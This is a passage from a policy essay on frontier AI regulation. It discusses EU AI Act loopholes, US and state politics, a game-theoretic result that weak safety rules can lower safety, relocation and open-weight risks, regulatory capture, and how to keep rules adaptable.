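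If the companies win this dispute, a developer could run its most capable models internally for years without having to show that it controls them. It would also have a reason to delay releases and keep the models for its own research. Article 2(8) seems to favour the companies when the use is a genuine test. Lawmakers could fix this by applying the duties to any model above a certain capability that can reach outside computers, whether or not it is for sale.

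### Washington and the states

American developers face no federal mandate, so they have to guess whether one is coming. In early November 2026, President Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). Two weeks later, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). His administration has relied on voluntary promises such as the White House Accord.

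The government can still act forcefully. The Commerce Department's June order led Anthropic to suspend a frontier model worldwide. But no published standard had specified what Anthropic could do to prevent such an order. Sudden intervention makes companies cautious, but it doesn't show them what to invent.

States have gone further than Congress, and California may soon add shutdown powers and mandatory testing. But Congress or the courts could override state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, though the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July to remove a ban on such laws from a budget bill. A developer deciding whether to spend $230 million to meet a state requirement would have to consider these risks when estimating how likely enforcement is.

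Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to the voter surveys Uuk describes. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* says strong legislation is much more likely, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Even without a law, hearings could show what is technically possible, as the EPA's hearings did for car exhaust.

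### How a weak rule can lower safety

A government that can't agree on a strict rule may settle for a weak one. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show that a weak rule can be worse than no rule.

Their model has a regulator, a creator that builds a general-purpose model, and an adapter that turns it into a product, such as a medical chatbot. They act in this order:

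1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the creator, the adapter or both.
2. The creator and adapter agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The creator builds the model to some level of safety, or quits.
4. The adapter improves it further, or quits.
5. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

In the simplest version, the revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose they divide the revenue equally. If the creator builds safety to *s₀* and the adapter raises it to *s₁*, their profits are:

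creator: *s₁*/2 − *s₀*²

adapter: *s₁*/2 − (*s₁* − *s₀*)²

| Rule | Creator's safety level | Final safety level | Creator's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Adapter must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Adapter must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Adapter must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Creator must reach 0.5 and adapter 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

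Without a rule, the adapter adds 0.25 to the safety level whatever the creator does. If the creator did nothing, the final level would fall to 0.25, and the creator would lose revenue. If a rule requires the adapter to reach 0.49, the adapter must make up whatever the creator leaves out. By doing nothing, the creator then saves its whole cost of 0.063 and loses only 0.005 in revenue. The finished product ends up slightly less safe than without the rule. With a minimum of 0.38, safety falls by almost a quarter.

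Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum has this effect for any revenue split that gives each company a share. A strict rule on the adapter alone does raise safety, but the creator can shift so much of the work onto the adapter that the adapter makes no profit.

Minimum levels for both companies work better. In the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. They couldn't have achieved this with a promise alone, because once the creator had done its part, the adapter would have gained by doing less than it had agreed, whereas the rule makes the promise binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

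They also claim that rules on both companies can improve performance, meaning how well the product does its job. In their main example, safety rises and performance stays the same. Their formulas suggest that performance rises when safety work makes performance work cheaper, and falls when safety work makes it more expensive. Training models on people's rankings of answers made them both safer and more helpful, so it is an example of the first case. Restricting an agent's internet access is probably an example of the second.

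The model assumes a single creator with no rivals, customers who pay for safety, safety that everyone can measure as a number, and a regulator that always enforces its rule. These assumptions leave out much that matters for frontier AI, so the model can't show how often weak rules backfire in practice. It does show a danger in proposals to regulate only the uses of AI, because a modest duty on hospitals or banks could let developers leave the safety work to them. The EU currently does the opposite: it has postponed many duties on high-risk uses while enforcing those on model makers. In the model's main example, regulating only the creator made products slightly safer, but less so than regulating both the creator and the businesses using its AI.

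### Moving abroad or to open weights

Even a strict rule could fail if developers move to countries without one. A company can relocate a research team more easily than a nuclear plant, and people can download an open-weight model anywhere.

Supporters of regulation reply that a government can regulate sales instead of laboratories. The AI Act covers foreign companies if they supply AI systems to Europe or if people there use their systems' output. A developer that moved from California to Singapore would still have to comply if it wanted European customers. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the resulting spread of European rules the Brussels effect.

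In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. About a month later, ChatGPT returned with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. OpenAI was willing to make some changes to regain access to even one medium-sized market. But it already knew how to make all of them, so this was an easier test than a demand for an unsolved scientific result would have been.

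Companies have also withheld models. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a multimodal Llama model, which could handle images as well as text, in the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". It objected mainly to data protection law, and it released the model elsewhere. Apple delayed some AI features in Europe that year, citing competition law. There is no clear public case of a frontier developer withholding a model everywhere because a law required proof of safety. No such law is in force, so it is unclear how companies would respond to one.

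Controlling market access gives a government little power over a model that people download privately or use in another country. The best open-weight models are now Chinese. A strict American or European rule could make them more popular, including among people who prefer models without safeguards.

How much this matters depends partly on the gap between American and Chinese developers. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reported that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one in a popular user ranking shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Chinese open-weight models are still some months behind. These comparisons cover only released models, but leading American companies have stronger unreleased ones.

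If American developers have a seven-month lead over Chinese developers, a requirement that delayed them once by three months would leave them ahead. A requirement that delayed every new generation of models by three months could eliminate that lead within three generations, unless Chinese developers slowed down too. They might slow down to the extent that they learn from American models.

Chip controls could preserve more of the lead. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation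 crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. But smuggling weakens the controls, and even a perfect export ban would only delay Chinese developers, because it would give them no reason to make their models more controllable.

An international agreement would address the problem more directly. Uuk reports that the EU is renewing its push for one through the G7, the G20 and the UN, hoping that the midterms have made American cooperation more likely. China also requires developers to register many public AI services after a security assessment, so they couldn't avoid regulation by moving there, although political content is a major focus of those assessments.

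### Rules that suit the largest companies

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The largest AI developers have the most expertise and lobbyists, and they can best afford to comply. The $230 million cost of the research is less than a day and a half of Anthropic's revenue, but almost half a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million annually.

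The GDPR provides some evidence that this happens even without a plot. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, the websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15%. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the overall change disappeared by the end of the year, but the change among advertising suppliers lasted.

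Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as most of the American proposals do with thresholds for revenue or computing power, but a small company may build a dangerous model. A government could instead require the same test of every developer and cover the cost for small ones.

A large developer can also use its influence to keep a rule weak. This threatens technology forcing more than a strict rule that excludes some rivals, because the strict rule would still make the remaining companies innovate. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, found in 2025 that more than half the members of the committee writing the AI Act's standards worked for companies or consultancies. These members have useful knowledge, but their employers can gain from vague or late standards. Regulators can reduce this conflict of interest by paying independent experts to write the tests and by publishing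 the drafts with a record of who requested each change.

A large developer may support regulation because it is willing to do more if its competitors have to do the same, so its support doesn't prove regulatory capture. Whether its current models would pass the test it proposes is better evidence of its motives.

### Rules that fall behind

A law that names a method or a particular kind of model could be obsolete before anyone enforces it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. Lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, and the Act won't take full effect until August 2028.

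The usual answer is to give regulators powers they can adapt. The Act states its duties on serious risks broadly and leaves much of the detail to the code of practice, which its drafters can revise more quickly than the Act. Without a new law, the Commission can also change the computing threshold at which it presumes that a model poses such risks. Its November question about models that are harder to monitor shows that a broad duty can cover a problem lawmakers hadn't described.

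However, flexibility gives developers less certainty. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the Act as a space for perpetual experimentation and argues that this makes it less stable. A developer is less likely to fund several years of research if the requirements may change before the work is finished. The code of practice also gives less certainty than an official standard, because following it doesn't create a presumption that a company complies. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

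A legislature can reduce this conflict by writing the aim and the deadline into the statute and letting the regulator update the test as models and interpretability methods improve. Each new test could apply only to models whose training began after the test was published, so that companies would know in advance what they had to meet.

The regulator would also need a narrow power to extend the deadline when nobody had found a way to comply, like the one-year delay carmakers got on exhaust standards, during which they had to meet interim limits. For AI, the interim limits might keep an unproven model off the internet. A company that couldn't show it had tried to comply should get no extension.
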